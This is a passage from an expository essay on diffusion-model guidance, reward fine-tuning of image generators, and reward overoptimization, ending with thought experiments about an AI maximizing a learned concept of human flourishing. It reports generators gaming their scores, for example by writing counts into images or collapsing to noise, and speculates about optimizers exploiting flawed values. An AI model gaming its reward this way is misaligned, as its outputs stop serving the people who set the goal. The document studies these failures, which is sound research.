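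Precision didn't suffer when Poleski and colleagues removed the fading of the push, even though the fading stops the sampler from driving confidence ever higher. Denoising is probably a more important safeguard, because it moves the image back toward something plausible at every step. Training the classifier on noisy images probably helps too, since the noise drowns out the kind of faint patterns that adversarial examples rely on.

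Because the diffusion model contributes so much to the image, the classifier's robustness matters less than it did for gradient ascent. Poleski and colleagues compared classifiers on a diffusion model trained on smaller images with labels. Ordinary guidance gave an FID of 2.97, and a robust classifier improved this only to 2.85.

### Guidance without a classifier

Ho and Salimans (2022) pointed out in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that following a classifier's gradient is also a way to attack a classifier, and that FID and the Inception Score both rely on a classifier network. Guided images might therefore score well on these metrics partly because they fool such networks.

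Their alternative uses no separate classifier. They train one diffusion model on labeled images but hide the label some of the time (10% or 20% worked well), so the same network learns both p(x|y) and p(x). At each sampling step they run it twice, once with the label and once without, and combine the results:

gradient of log p(x) + w × [gradient of log p(x|y) − gradient of log p(x)].

By Bayes' rule, the difference in brackets is the gradient of log p(y|x). The two halves of the model together therefore imply a classifier that scores an image by how much more probable it is with the label than without it.

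The formula targets the same p(x) p(y|x)^w as before. If both densities were exact, the implied p(y|x) could never exceed 1. Training doesn't enforce this limit on the two learned estimates, and Ho and Salimans note that the difference between the estimates generally isn't the gradient of any classifier.

With images 128 pixels on a side, they got the following results. (They number their scale from 0. Here, 1 means ordinary sampling from the class.)

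| Guidance scale | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.4 | 158 |
| 2 | 7.9 | 298 |
| 5 | 21.5 | 421 |

As with classifier guidance, a little classifier-free guidance improves the FID and a lot makes it much worse. The Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier can label the images confidently, keeps rising, so an engineer who tuned the guidance scale by that score alone would again set it far too high. Since classifier-free guidance doesn't use a classifier's gradient, Ho and Salimans conclude that the gains don't depend on fooling a classifier.

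Classifier-free guidance is now standard in text-to-image models, with the text prompt in place of the label. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) explains its advantage with an argument that also applies to the dispute over faces. A classifier can ignore most of an image and still predict the label correctly, whereas a model of p(x|y) has to account for the whole image. Classifier-free guidance gets its signal from two generative models, both of which learned what whole images look like.

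### What high scales cost

Text-to-image models usually run at higher scales than the ones that gave Ho and Salimans their best FID. Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026), in *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, tested a version of FLUX.2, a recent image generator, for which 6.25 is a recommended scale. At a scale of 1, its pictures for a single prompt varied widely in layout, lighting, pose and style. At 6.25, its pictures of a corgi in space all showed the dog cycling past a galaxy in the same pose, and differed only in their lighting and the design of the bicycle. Its pictures of houses still showed different buildings at a scale of 13. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports that measures of diversity also fell for an older model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, as the scale rose from 3.5 to 7.5.

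The other common symptom is oversaturation, meaning colors that are too strong. Guidance extrapolates, so it can overshoot. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the model's estimate of a pixel's red value is 0.5 without the prompt and 0.6 with it. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the combined estimate is 0.5 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 1.25, which is above the maximum of 1. *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures* (2026) reports the same saturation in video and treats it as a case of guidance amplifying attributes the user didn't request.

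In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) worked out both kinds of change exactly for a simplified model. Guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes each cluster of images in the class. It also concentrates the samples around one prototype, the image the sampler produces when its starting noise is all zeros. This resembles pulling StyleGAN's inputs toward the center, which gives clean but similar faces.

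They then checked the prediction on a FLUX model, using prompts that produce two versions of a picture about equally often, such as a subject facing left or right. As the scale rose, a growing share of 512 samples matched the prototype's version, but the other version never disappeared. Their theory also limits how far the collapse can go.

A strongly guided image is typically a vivid, rather stereotyped example of its class. It looks noticeably different from a typical photograph, but much more like one than like static.

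Metzer and colleagues measure the gain from raising the scale as the rise in the average log-probability that the implied classifier gives to the prompt. They compare this gain with the KL divergence from ordinary sampling with that prompt. No sampler or fine-tuned model can achieve a larger gain than the tilted distribution at the same divergence. As the scale w increases, the tilted distribution's divergence grows w − 1 times as fast as its gain, which is equally fast at a scale of 2 and 6.5 times as fast at 7.5.

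### A sampler that misses its target

Real guidance falls short of that ideal curve because it doesn't sample from its target distribution, p(x) p(y|x)^w. Sampling correctly would require raising the classifier's probability for each clean image to the power w, then working out how adding noise changes the resulting distribution. Guidance instead raises the classifier's probability for the noisy image to the power w, which generally gives a different result.

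*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with two classes that don't overlap. Every clean image then has a class probability of exactly 0 or 1, and raising 0 or 1 to a power changes nothing, so the target is the same for every scale w above zero. But a noisy image could still turn into a member of either class, so its probability may be 0.5. The correct push there is the gradient of log P, whatever the scale, while the sampler applies w times as much. The extra push carries samples to the edge of their class that is farthest from the other class, even though the target gives that edge no extra weight.

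Chidambaram and colleagues also prove that, however small the average error in the learned density gradient, a large enough guidance scale can send nearly every sample outside the data. At high scales, a sample first moves beyond the real data and then returns. If the learned gradient has errors out there, as it probably will, the sample may never come back. The researchers suggest using the largest scale at which samples don't move out and return.

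In *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) calculated the mismatch for a single number that follows a bell curve. Guidance makes the sampler that adds fresh noise at each step produce a different distribution from the one that adds none. At a guidance scale of 5, the target has a variance of 0.33, but the sampler with fresh noise gives 0.22 and the one without gives 0.06, so both produce less variety than the target. Bradley and Nakkiran also show that guidance with fresh noise is equivalent to alternating between an ordinary denoising step for the class and a step that sharpens the image toward the tilted distribution at that noise level.

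Some of the damage in the experiments at high guidance scales comes from the sampler, so not all of it is evidence of what a high class probability looks like.

### Recent corrections

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 reduce the damage without lowering the scale. Adaptive Projected Guidance, which *CFG-Ctrl* (2026) describes, reduces the part of the guidance that points in the same direction as the model's own prediction and so mainly strengthens existing colors and contrasts. It keeps the rest, which produces most of the improvement in quality. Metzer and colleagues found that it gave a better tradeoff than ordinary guidance on two FLUX.2 models but made little difference on simpler ones.

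*Guidance Breaks the Fitted Operator* (Zhang, 2026) traces some oversaturation to the size of the sampler's steps and corrects it by changing one coefficient, without extra computation. On models of tiny photographs, the change improved the FID in all nine settings tested. Zhang presents it as a way to stabilize sampling at high guidance scales and doesn't claim that it improves images in general.

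*CACFG* (2026) adjusts guidance for the curvature of the sampler's path. This correction keeps saturation roughly constant as the guidance scale rises, and helps most at high scales. The corrected images scored better on the paper's image-quality metrics, but HPSv2, a reward model trained on people's preferences between images, gave higher scores to the uncorrected ones. The paper treats this disagreement as a failure of the reward model.

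Diffusion models may also be able to do without guidance. *Correction Training for Diffusion Models* (2026) trains a model to correct its own predictions during sampling. The images are about as realistic as guided ones, with more variety and less oversaturation. If this result holds more widely, much of the benefit of guidance may have come from compensating for a diffusion model's errors, and better models would need less guidance. Pfrommer and colleagues also suggest that better unconditional models could make guidance less useful.

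### Guiding plans toward reward

Some of Grace's defenders thought an advanced AI might plan similarly. A diffusion planner starts with a random sequence of states and actions and removes the noise until a plan remains. Engineers train it on recorded behavior, so an unguided sample is a plan typical of that behavior. To get better plans, they guide the sampling with a second network that predicts a plan's return (its total reward).

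Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, describe the target as p(plan) × exp(return), a tilted distribution with β = 1. They argue that the usual training method gives the wrong guidance for this target. That method trains the second network to predict the average return of the plans that a noisy plan could turn into, but the tilt requires the logarithm of the average of exp(return), which depends much more on the best outcomes.

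Suppose a noisy plan will turn into one with a return of 10 with probability q, and otherwise into one with a return of 0. The average return is 10q, so the network's guidance favors increases in q at a constant rate of 10. The correct rate is about 100 when q is 1% and about 2 when q is 50%, so the network's guidance is about ten times too weak in the first case and five times too strong in the second.

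Lee and Choi prove that, for some noisy plans, the error in the gradient grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of dimensions, so the error should be largest for long plans in complicated settings. These errors push a plan away from the feasible ones as it forms, and the result may be physically impossible. To correct this, they find the few recorded plans closest to the current one after each guided step and move it back toward the region those plans span. This improved results on standard tests, including one in which a simulated robot must cross a maze.

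In 2022, one of Soares's critics said that as guidance in these planners gets stronger, the plans have higher utility but become increasingly unrealistic. The critic gave no measurements, but Lee and Choi's analysis is a good reason to expect this. In Dhariwal and Nichol's experiments, by contrast, precision rose as guidance got stronger.

The difference probably lies in what gets a high score. A picture that is easy to recognize as a corgi is usually also a decent picture of one, but a plan with a higher predicted return isn't necessarily more feasible. It may be less feasible, since a path through the walls of a maze would get a robot to the end sooner. Predicted returns can also exceed 1, while a classifier's probability can't.

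### A model that has never seen a face

In 2022, a commenter made the testable prediction that a classifier would struggle to guide a diffusion model to good faces if the model's training images contained none. The commenter expected weird, nightmarish results because guidance gives up some quality to keep images typical. This sacrifices little quality when the goal is as common as a face. But the commenter thought most good futures would look strange by today's standards, so an AI that stayed close to familiar plans couldn't reach them.

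The arithmetic of guidance supports the prediction. Suppose the face-free model produces a carved mask once in a million draws and a real human face once in 10^50 draws, and the classifier rates the mask at 0.95 and the face at 0.9999. The guidance scale would have to reach nearly 2,000 before faces outnumbered masks. By then, any meaningless pattern that also scores 0.9999 and is less rare than the faces would outnumber them too. The cap on probability that kept static out of Dhariwal and Nichol's images also limits how much guidance can favor faces. Among images the classifier rates close to 1, the base distribution determines which ones appear, and it contains almost no faces.

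The closest guidance experiments don't show whether a classifier can guide a diffusion model to generate a class it has never seen. Poleski and colleagues describe their method as a way to generate classes that a model hasn't learned to produce on request, but their model had seen unlabeled photographs of those classes. Classifier guidance alone reached an FID of 7.3, worse than the 4.1 reached when the diffusion model had also learned the labels. A class missing entirely from the training data should be harder to generate.

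Recovering a concept that was erased from a trained model also doesn't show that guidance can create something the model never learned, because the erasure may only have hidden the concept. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), Minh Pham and colleagues recovered supposedly erased concepts without changing the models' weights, by searching for inputs that stood in for the missing words. The erasure had mostly hidden the concepts rather than removed them.

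Some evidence on classifiers counts against the strongest form of the prediction. Santurkar and colleagues got recognizable dogs and birds from a robust classifier without a diffusion model, and Fort and Whitaker got recognizable scenes from CLIP. A good enough classifier can evidently supply a lot of information about how things look. A diffusion model trained without faces would still have learned about skin, hair, light and shadow, so it could supply some of the rest. Recognizable faces therefore seem possible, but faces that pass for photographs seem much less likely, because Santurkar and colleagues' images were far from matching the statistics of real ones.

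A few examples may work better than a classifier. In *Art-Free Generative Models* (2024), Hui Ren and colleagues trained a text-to-image model on data with the art removed, then taught it particular artistic styles by training a small add-on with a few examples of each. People judged the results comparable to those of models trained on large amounts of art. This is closer to what one of Soares's critics described in replying that a planning AI would retrain on the results of its own plans and so gradually learn to do things nobody had done before.

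Retraining avoids the problem by moving the base distribution, but this also weakens the protection the base distribution gave. Suppose guidance can make a plan at most 100 times as common in each round, and the AI then trains on the result. Five rounds can make the plan up to 10 billion times as common. That could be enough to reach an excellent plan no person would have thought of, or one that the reward model badly overrates.

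## Fine-tuning diffusion models on aesthetic and preference scores

Unlike guidance, which leaves a diffusion model's weights unchanged, fine-tuning trains them further until the model's ordinary samples score higher. The training takes hours, but generating each image afterwards takes no longer than before. Each round of training also shifts the model's distribution, as happens when a planner retrains on its own plans.

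### A number for how much people like a picture

In the best-known early experiments, the score came from a very simple model. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes this aesthetic predictor from LAION, an organization that publishes image collections for AI training. The predictor estimates how much people would like an image, on a scale from 1 to 10. Its second version was trained on 176,000 ratings of AI-generated pictures, 15,000 rated logos, and 250,000 photographs from a photography contest website.

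The predictor doesn't work on pixels directly. CLIP, the network that matches images with captions, first turns the image into a list of numbers, e, called an embedding. The score is then

s(x) = w · e + b,

a weighted sum plus a constant, with w and b fitted to the ratings. Schuhmann's team also tried networks with more layers. Some of these predicted the ratings slightly more accurately, but the team kept the weighted sum because its ranking of web images looked best to them.

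Because the predictor's score is a weighted sum of image features, it doesn't peak at a moderate amount of any feature. If a painterly look raises the score, a more painterly look raises it further, even past the point where people would stop liking it. The score also doesn't depend on the prompt, so a sunset gets the same score whether or not the user asked for one. A model could therefore get the highest possible average score by making the same picture every time.

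LAION used the predictor to sort 2.37 billion web images. About a quarter scored 5 or higher, and about one in 3,800 scored 6.5 or higher. Stable Diffusion's developers trained its first version on the images that scored at least 5, so the model already tended to produce high-scoring images before anyone fine-tuned it.

### Rewarding the steps that led to a good picture

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) introduced denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO) in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. It treats denoising as a series of decisions and makes the decisions that led to high-scoring images more likely.

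Number the noisy images from x₅₀, which is pure noise, down to x₀, the finished picture. It is hard to calculate the probability of a finished picture, because a great many different series of noisy images could lead to it. But the probability of a single step is easy. The sampler draws x_{k−1} from a bell curve centered on the network's prediction, μ(x_k), with a fixed variance σ², so

log p(x_{k−1} | x_k) = −‖x_{k−1} − μ(x_k)‖² / (2σ²) + a constant.

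DDPO then uses a standard result from reinforcement learning. The gradient of any probability p is p times the gradient of log p, so the gradient of the average score, with respect to the network's weights, is

average of [ s(x₀) × the sum over all steps of the gradient of log p(x_{k−1} | x_k) ].

In each round, the computer generates 256 images and compares each image's score with the running average for the same prompt. Suppose pictures of wolves average 6.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. An image that scores 6.6 gets a weight of +2, and one that scores 5.7 gets −1. Training moves each prediction μ(x_k) toward the step that the sampler happened to take for the better image, and away from the step it took for the worse one.

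All 50 steps get the same credit, although many of them had nothing to do with the result. Over thousands of images, the irrelevant changes mostly cancel out. The method needs only the score, not its gradient, so it works for almost anything a computer can measure, including the size of the image file.

### Passing the gradient back through the sampler

Many scores come from neural networks and do have gradients. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) uses these gradients in a method called DRaFT. DRaFT generates an image, calculates how each pixel affects the score, and works backward through the denoising steps to find how each of the generator's weights affects those pixels. It then changes the weights to raise the score. This is close to gradient ascent on pixels, except that DRaFT changes the image indirectly, by changing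 the generator's weights.

Clark and colleagues didn't change the original weights. They used LoRA, which adds a small trainable part to each of many layers. If a layer originally turns an input h into Wh, the new layer gives

Wh + BAh,

where W stays fixed and A and B are narrow matrices with far fewer numbers. On the aesthetic predictor, the most efficient version of DRaFT learned more than 200 times faster than DDPO.

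Passing the gradient back through only the last sampling step worked better than passing it through all 50. Stable Diffusion 1.4 initially scored 0.270 on the preference model HPSv2. Training through all 50 steps raised the score to 0.303, and training through only the last step raised it to 0.347. Gradients multiply from step to step, so a factor of 1.2 per step would grow to about 9,000 over 50 steps. Every step uses the same added weights, so training through only the last one still changed the whole process.

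### What the early runs produced

Black and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the aesthetic predictor, using the names of 45 common animals as prompts. The model went from making naturalistic pictures to making artistic drawings. The predictor's high scores for drawings had some basis, since the pictures people had rated highest were mostly artwork, but someone who wanted a photograph of a wolf would now get a drawing.

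Fine-tuning on other scores also produced shortcuts. When Black and colleagues rewarded small image files, the backgrounds disappeared and the animals became smooth. In another experiment, they rewarded similarity between the prompt and a caption that a separate model wrote for the picture. The pictures matched their prompts much better, but nearly all of them became more like cartoons or illustrations, a style the prompts hadn't requested. Black and colleagues suggest this happened because animals washing dishes or playing chess appear mostly in illustrations, or because the captioning model recognizes cartoons more easily.

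When the prompt specified a number of animals, the generator learned to write that number in the picture. One image has "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles, and the model that described the image based its count of six on the text.

Clark and colleagues found that the images improved at first, but with longer training the model eventually made nearly the same high-scoring picture every time. They also report that an error had affected DDPO's original aesthetic results, and that the corrected method reached an average score of 7.4 after 50,000 images. Only one in 3,800 of LAION's web images scored even 6.5, so the fine-tuned model routinely made pictures that outscored nearly all of them.

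Black and colleagues looked through the saved versions of each model and took the examples in their paper from the last one before the images started to deteriorate, without trying to solve over-optimization itself. The drawings of animals therefore show what a high aesthetic score looks like at a stopping point chosen by a person.

*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) attributed reward overoptimization partly to early training experience having too much influence on what the network learns later. It proposed a modified training method and described learning from several rewards as under-explored.

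### Stable Diffusion 3.5, with and without a penalty

More recent experiments use larger models and often apply a KL penalty for moving away from the base distribution. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow-matching model closely related to diffusion models. Its sampler normally adds no fresh noise, but reinforcement learning requires some randomness for exploration, so they switched to an equivalent sampler that does add noise. They generated a group of images for each prompt and compared each image's score with the group's average.

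Two of the scores Liu and colleagues used came from automatic checks rather than human taste. GenEval uses an object detector to check whether a picture has the right objects in the right numbers, colors and positions. The text score compares the writing in the picture with the writing the prompt asked for. To look for side effects, they generated pictures for a separate set of varied prompts and scored them with other models, including the aesthetic predictor and DeQA, which rates image quality.

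| Training | Score trained on | DeQA quality | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | GenEval 0.63, text 0.59 | 4.07 | 5.39 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 |
| GenEval, KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 |
| Text, KL penalty | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 |

The penalty preserved most of the quality while barely lowering the trained score, although those runs took longer. Liu and colleagues still saw occasional reward hacking on certain prompts.

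Liu and colleagues also trained on PickScore, a reward model that learned from people's choices between pairs of images. Without a penalty, the quality ratings didn't fall, but the pictures converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. Liu and colleagues think the ratings stayed up because the models that produce them overlap with PickScore. Each rating also covers only one picture, so it can't measure how similar the pictures are to each other.

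He et al. trained the same base model on the text score for 600 steps. In the table below, HPSv3 is a newer version of HPSv2, and diversity measures how much pictures for the same prompt differ.

| Training on text rendering | Text | Aesthetic | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 5.07 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.93 | 4.67 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| No penalty, unscaled rewards | 0.92 | 4.88 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
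| KL penalty, unscaled rewards | 0.86 | 5.08 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 5.07 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GARDO, 1,400 steps | 0.96 | 5.02 | 9.51 | 21.03 |

The usual method divides each image's advantage over its group by the group's standard deviation, and "unscaled rewards" means training without this division. If three pictures score 0.900, 0.901 and 0.902, the division gives the best one the same weight as if they had scored 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so the model learns from differences that may mean nothing. Leaving out the division reduced the damage by itself, so the fair test of the KL penalty is to compare the two rows with unscaled rewards. The penalty restored the aesthetic score and most of the diversity, but lowered the text score from 0.92 to 0.86.

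GARDO, He and colleagues' own method, applies the penalty only to the most suspicious images, roughly a tenth of the batch. It measures suspicion by comparing an image's rank on the text score with its average rank under two other reward models, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. Suppose an image beats 95% of the batch on the text score but only 20% and 30% on the other two. Its suspicion value is 95% minus the average of 25%, or 70%. An image that beats 95%, 90% and 80% gets only 10%.

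GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current one every 100 steps, or sooner if the two drift too far apart, so the total distance from the original model has no fixed limit. The slight decline in the last row of the table could be a sign of this. GARDO also gives extra weight to above-average pictures that look different from others in their group.

These results are good, but the table makes GARDO look somewhat better than it is. The method uses the aesthetic predictor to decide which images to penalize, so the aesthetic score isn't an independent test. The reward for diversity and the measure of diversity also come from the same vision network. HPSv3, which the method doesn't use, supports a more modest claim. After training on text, GARDO's images scored about the same on HPSv3 as the base model's. After training on GenEval, they scored 9.27, a little below the base model's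 9.70 but far above the 6.73 of the run without a penalty.

### Pictures the base model almost never makes

He et al. object to an ordinary KL penalty mainly because it also discourages good pictures that are rare. They trained the model to draw between one and nine objects, then asked for ten. The base model got this right 1% of the time. Training with a fairly strong KL penalty raised this to 9%, training without one raised it to 28%, and training with their method, GARDO, raised it to 38%.

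Black and colleagues saw something similar with DDPO. Their base model never drew a dolphin riding a bike, so training on that prompt alone would have produced nothing to reward. The pictures could improve only because the model was also learning from easier prompts, such as other animals on bikes.

This is relevant to the 2022 prediction that it would be hard to use a classifier to get good faces from a model that had never been trained on them. Fine-tuning can clearly make pictures common even if they were almost absent from the base distribution. But the base model had already been trained on dolphins, bikes and groups of objects, so fine-tuning only had to combine them. The examples suggest that fine-tuning on a score can teach a model new arrangements of familiar things, which is easier than teaching it what a face looks like.

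### Does a KL penalty only slow the damage?

In May 2026, Liang, Zhang and Yang were less favorable to KL penalties in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*. They agreed that a penalty slows the rise in reward, but found that once runs with and without one reached similar rewards, their images showed similar kinds of hacking. On this view, the penalty mostly changes how long training takes. Black and colleagues had raised the same possibility in 2023, citing Gao, Schulman and Hilton's work on language models.

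There is a good theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose each round of training multiplied every image's probability by exp(η s(x)) and then rescaled the probabilities so that they added up to 1. After n rounds, the distribution would be proportional to

p(x) exp(nη s(x)).

This is the tilted distribution with β = 1/(nη). Perfect training with a KL penalty of strength β would end at the same distribution. With η = 0.05, for example, a run without a penalty would reach the β = 1 distribution after 20 rounds, and stopping it there would give the same distribution of images as a finished run with a penalty of β = 1. In this idealized case, Liang and colleagues are right, and two runs with equal rewards can't be told apart.

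In real training, all images share the same weights, so a change that improves the lettering on signs can also damage the fur on dogs, even if that damage isn't needed for a higher text score. A KL penalty discourages such accidental changes, but it can't do much about changes that are necessary for a high score. How similar the two runs look should therefore depend on how much of the damage is accidental.

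The main table in He et al. contradicts Liang et al. less than it seems to. The run with an ordinary penalty kept its quality but reached a text score of only 0.86, so it may have been at an earlier stage. GARDO reached the same score as the run without a penalty and did much better on side effects, but it changes several things besides adding a penalty.

He and colleagues ran a second experiment with a different training method, and its results give each side some support. They trained on GenEval and continued one of the penalized runs for three times as long.

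| Training on GenEval | GenEval | Aesthetic | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, 400 steps | 0.72 | 4.87 | 11.51 | 13.87 |
| KL penalty, 1,200 steps | 0.90 | 4.55 | 10.04 | 13.70 |
| No penalty, 400 steps | 0.94 | 4.23 | 5.66 | 11.78 |

As the penalized run gained reward, its other scores fell, as Liang and colleagues would predict. Its GenEval score rose about four-fifths of the way to the level of the run without a penalty, while its aesthetic score fell half of the way to that run's level, HPSv3 a quarter, and diversity less than a tenth. The penalty therefore prevented some of these losses rather than only delaying them, unless most of the losses come with the last few points of GenEval.

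The clearest conflict is with Liu and colleagues, who say that a KL penalty is not equivalent to early stopping. Their two GenEval runs both reached 0.95, but the quality rating was 4.01 with the penalty and 2.77 without it.

Differences between the experiments may explain part of the disagreement. Liang and colleagues trained without classifier-free guidance, and without it their base model scored only 0.20 on GenEval and almost zero on text. A penalty for moving away from such a weak model preserves less quality. Liang and colleagues also described how the images looked, and their examples of faults are in the kind of pictures they trained on. Liu and colleagues measured quality on a separate set of prompts, where more of the damage is likely to be accidental.

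The evidence so far favors Liu and colleagues on the narrow question, since a well-chosen penalty can preserve quality at the same reward. But Liang and colleagues are right that a penalty doesn't correct the reward. If a blank background helps the detector find four giraffes, enough training will still push the model to remove the background.

### Missing backgrounds and extra details

The artifacts in these experiments depend on what the score doesn't measure. Liang et al. found that rewards from automatic checks tend to cause the most obvious artifacts. GenEval checks only the objects, so the objects come out correctly while the background becomes simple or disappears. He et al. saw noisy pictures with blurred backgrounds and ripples along sharp edges.

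Training on rewards learned from human preferences tends to produce a recurring style, with the same colors and layouts for many prompts. HPSv2 generally gives higher scores to pictures that are more colorful and less like photographs. When He and colleagues trained a larger model on it without their safeguards, the pictures gained unnecessary details, some of them undesirable. Clark and colleagues' model sometimes added elaborate detail even when the prompt called for a simple drawing. In each case, training exaggerated qualities that people often like in moderation.

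### Which remedies help

Training on several rewards can delay shortcuts, because a shortcut that raises one score may lower another. When Liang and colleagues trained on a preference score together with GenEval, the backgrounds came back and the right objects stayed, but each score improved more slowly. With three rewards, GenEval reached 0.92 instead of 0.98, and the preference score 0.31 instead of 0.36. The shortcuts still returned with enough training, so Liang and colleagues recommend stopping early even with several rewards.

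One likely reason is that the reward models share weaknesses. HPSv2 and PickScore both started from the same version of CLIP, and the aesthetic predictor also works on CLIP embeddings, so an image that scores too high on one may score too high on the others. But their scores also differ a lot. When Clark and colleagues trained on PickScore, the HPSv2 score rose only about a fifth as much as when they trained on HPSv2 directly. Much of a model's gain on one preference score may therefore be specific to that score.

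GARDO uses the extra reward models as an ensemble, only to identify pictures whose main score looks too high. The generator isn't trained to maximize their scores, which avoids some of the slowdown. In the GARDO experiments, a generator trained on a mixture of 80% text score, 10% aesthetic score and 10% ImageReward learned to write text considerably more slowly than one trained with GARDO. But an ensemble can detect only the errors on which its members disagree, so if all three models overrate the same kind of picture, the gate doesn't flag it.

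Early stopping is the easiest remedy, because it requires only saved copies of the model from different stages of training. However, the training score can't be used to decide when to stop, so somebody has to look at the pictures or use a different measure. A glance is enough to judge drawings of wolves.

Clark and colleagues compared three remedies by training on HPSv2 and checking the results with PickScore. Shrinking the LoRA weights after training worked better than early stopping or a KL penalty. If a layer computes Wh + αBAh, then α = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, α = 0 gives the original, and values in between blend the two. They used α = 0.75 for their main model. Changing α requires no retraining, whereas each new strength of KL penalty requires another training run.

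Restoring variety has proved harder. Clark and colleagues randomly switched off up to 95% of the units in the aesthetic predictor during training, but the pictures still became nearly identical. Adding a reward for differences between pictures made them more varied but overly stylized. GARDO seems to work better, probably because it rewards unusual pictures only if they already score above average. On GenEval, it raised diversity from 19.98 to 24.95, above the base model's 21.84.

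### Why the pictures usually stay recognizable

Most of these over-optimized images still show something recognizable, whereas gradient ascent on pixels often reaches a very high score with an image that looks like static. Both methods optimize for a high score, so it isn't obvious why their results differ so much.

Clark and colleagues came close to a direct comparison by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion so that an ordinary ImageNet classifier would label its pictures of mice, dogs and bears as cats. The fine-tuned model gave the animals cat-like fur but left their shapes mostly unchanged, so a person would still see an animal, such as a strange-looking mouse. A search over pixels could have produced the same label by adding faint noise.

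Fine-tuning probably gives different results from a search over pixels because it works through the generator. A search over pixels can adjust each pixel separately to exploit one classifier on one image. Fine-tuning can change a picture only by changing weights that also affect every other picture, and the same weights have to work from new random noise each time. This makes it hard to produce a precise pattern of noise in the picture, but easy to change the texture of fur, because the generator can already draw many kinds of fur.

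DDPO is also limited because it learns only from pictures it has sampled. Suppose the base model makes some meaningless but high-scoring pattern once in a billion draws. If the model didn't change, the chance of seeing that pattern in a run of 50,000 images would be about one in 20,000. To reach it, training would have to pass through intermediate pictures with steadily rising scores. There may be no such path from a photograph of a wolf to static if the aesthetic predictor gives low scores to the pictures in between. DRaFT follows the score's gradient, so it doesn't need to find a high-scoring picture by chance, but it can still change the pictures only by adjusting the generator.

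Researchers also stop early. Black and colleagues chose their examples from before the decline, and Clark and colleagues' smaller runs lasted only 2,000 updates of four images each. Nobody has shown that these models reached the highest score they could, so the pictures don't show what images at that maximum would look like.

Starting from a pretrained generator doesn't guarantee recognizable images, because fine-tuning can change the generator too. Black and colleagues showed this by rewarding a model for producing images with large file sizes. Added texture makes a file slightly larger, and random noise is very hard to compress, so the model could steadily increase its reward by moving from photographs toward noise. It first added sharp edges and fine grain to its animals, and with more training it produced only noise. Clark and colleagues tried a similar reward with DRaFT, and one of their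 over-optimized images shows an intermediate stage, a harshly textured but still recognizable octopus with more than eight arms.

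## Whether an AI that values humans would sample or maximize

In the fine-tuning experiments, engineers chose the score, decided how strongly to optimize it, and stopped when the pictures got worse. If a powerful AI made its own plans and had some preference for people to flourish, nobody outside it would make those decisions. Its concept of flourishing might need to be accurate only for familiar kinds of life, or also for the strangest things it could create, depending on how it chose among plans.

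### The top of a learned concept

In the simplest model, an agent predicts the outcome of each plan it could carry out, scores each outcome by how well it satisfies the agent's preferences, and picks the plan with the highest score. Only the top-ranked plan affects what happens. Even if the agent's concept of flourishing matched the human one for every life anyone has lived, the agent would still choose something other than those lives if it scored higher.

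In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Davis accepts part of Grace's case. Language models put English adjectives in the usual order, with size before color and color before origin, though nobody programmed the rule in. A philosopher who had argued that "English is fragile" would have been wrong about these models. But Davis doesn't think such a learned function, or an image classifier, is safe for guiding an enormous search.

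The 2022 argument about essays was about the same point. Soares's defender later narrowed the original claim, saying that writing a very good essay depends more on reliably recognizing a good one than on being able to write many typical ones. A critic answered that being able to judge essays isn't enough to write one, because a classifier learns the boundaries of a category but not its contents, so a writer needs both abilities.

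The critic seems right about ordinary good essays, because there are plenty of examples to learn from and the judge only has to pick out the better drafts. The defender's point becomes stronger as the standard rises. Nobody has examples of the most persuasive essay possible, and a search for it might exploit the reader's weaknesses instead of improving the argument.

### What a fixed budget buys

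Suppose an AI's concept of a flourishing person is a score between 0 and 1, and the AI maximizes the total score of everything it makes. A real person takes 1,000 units of resources to make and scores 0.95. A degenerate item, which nobody would recognize as a person, takes 1 unit and scores 0.99. With a million units, the AI can make 1,000 people, for a total of 950, or a million degenerate items, for a total of 990,000, so it makes only degenerate items.

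The item's slightly higher score barely affects this result. If the item scored only 0.01, a million copies would still total 10,000, more than ten times as much as the people. The AI would choose people only if the item scored less than 0.00095. So besides ranking people above everything else, the AI's concept has to give a score of almost zero to everything the AI could make with few resources.

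Caring more doesn't help either, because an AI that spent a thousand times as much on this preference would just buy a thousand times as many items. A taste for variety helps only slightly. If the AI treats people and items as two different goods and maximizes the sum of the square roots of their total scores, it spends about 0.1% of the budget on people, which isn't quite enough for one person.

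An AI that sampled from a learned distribution of people would behave very differently from one that maximized a classifier. If one draw in a billion gave the degenerate item, a million units would produce about 1,000 people and almost certainly no degenerate items. The item is possible in both cases, and the AI's concept makes the same mistake about it.

The example assumes that a degenerate item with a very high score exists and that the AI can find it. People can usually recognize the images that robust classifiers score highest, which suggests that better training could make such items rarer. That would be less reassuring for an AI with limited resources, since an item that takes few resources to make needs only a modest score to win.

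### "Free people getting what they want"

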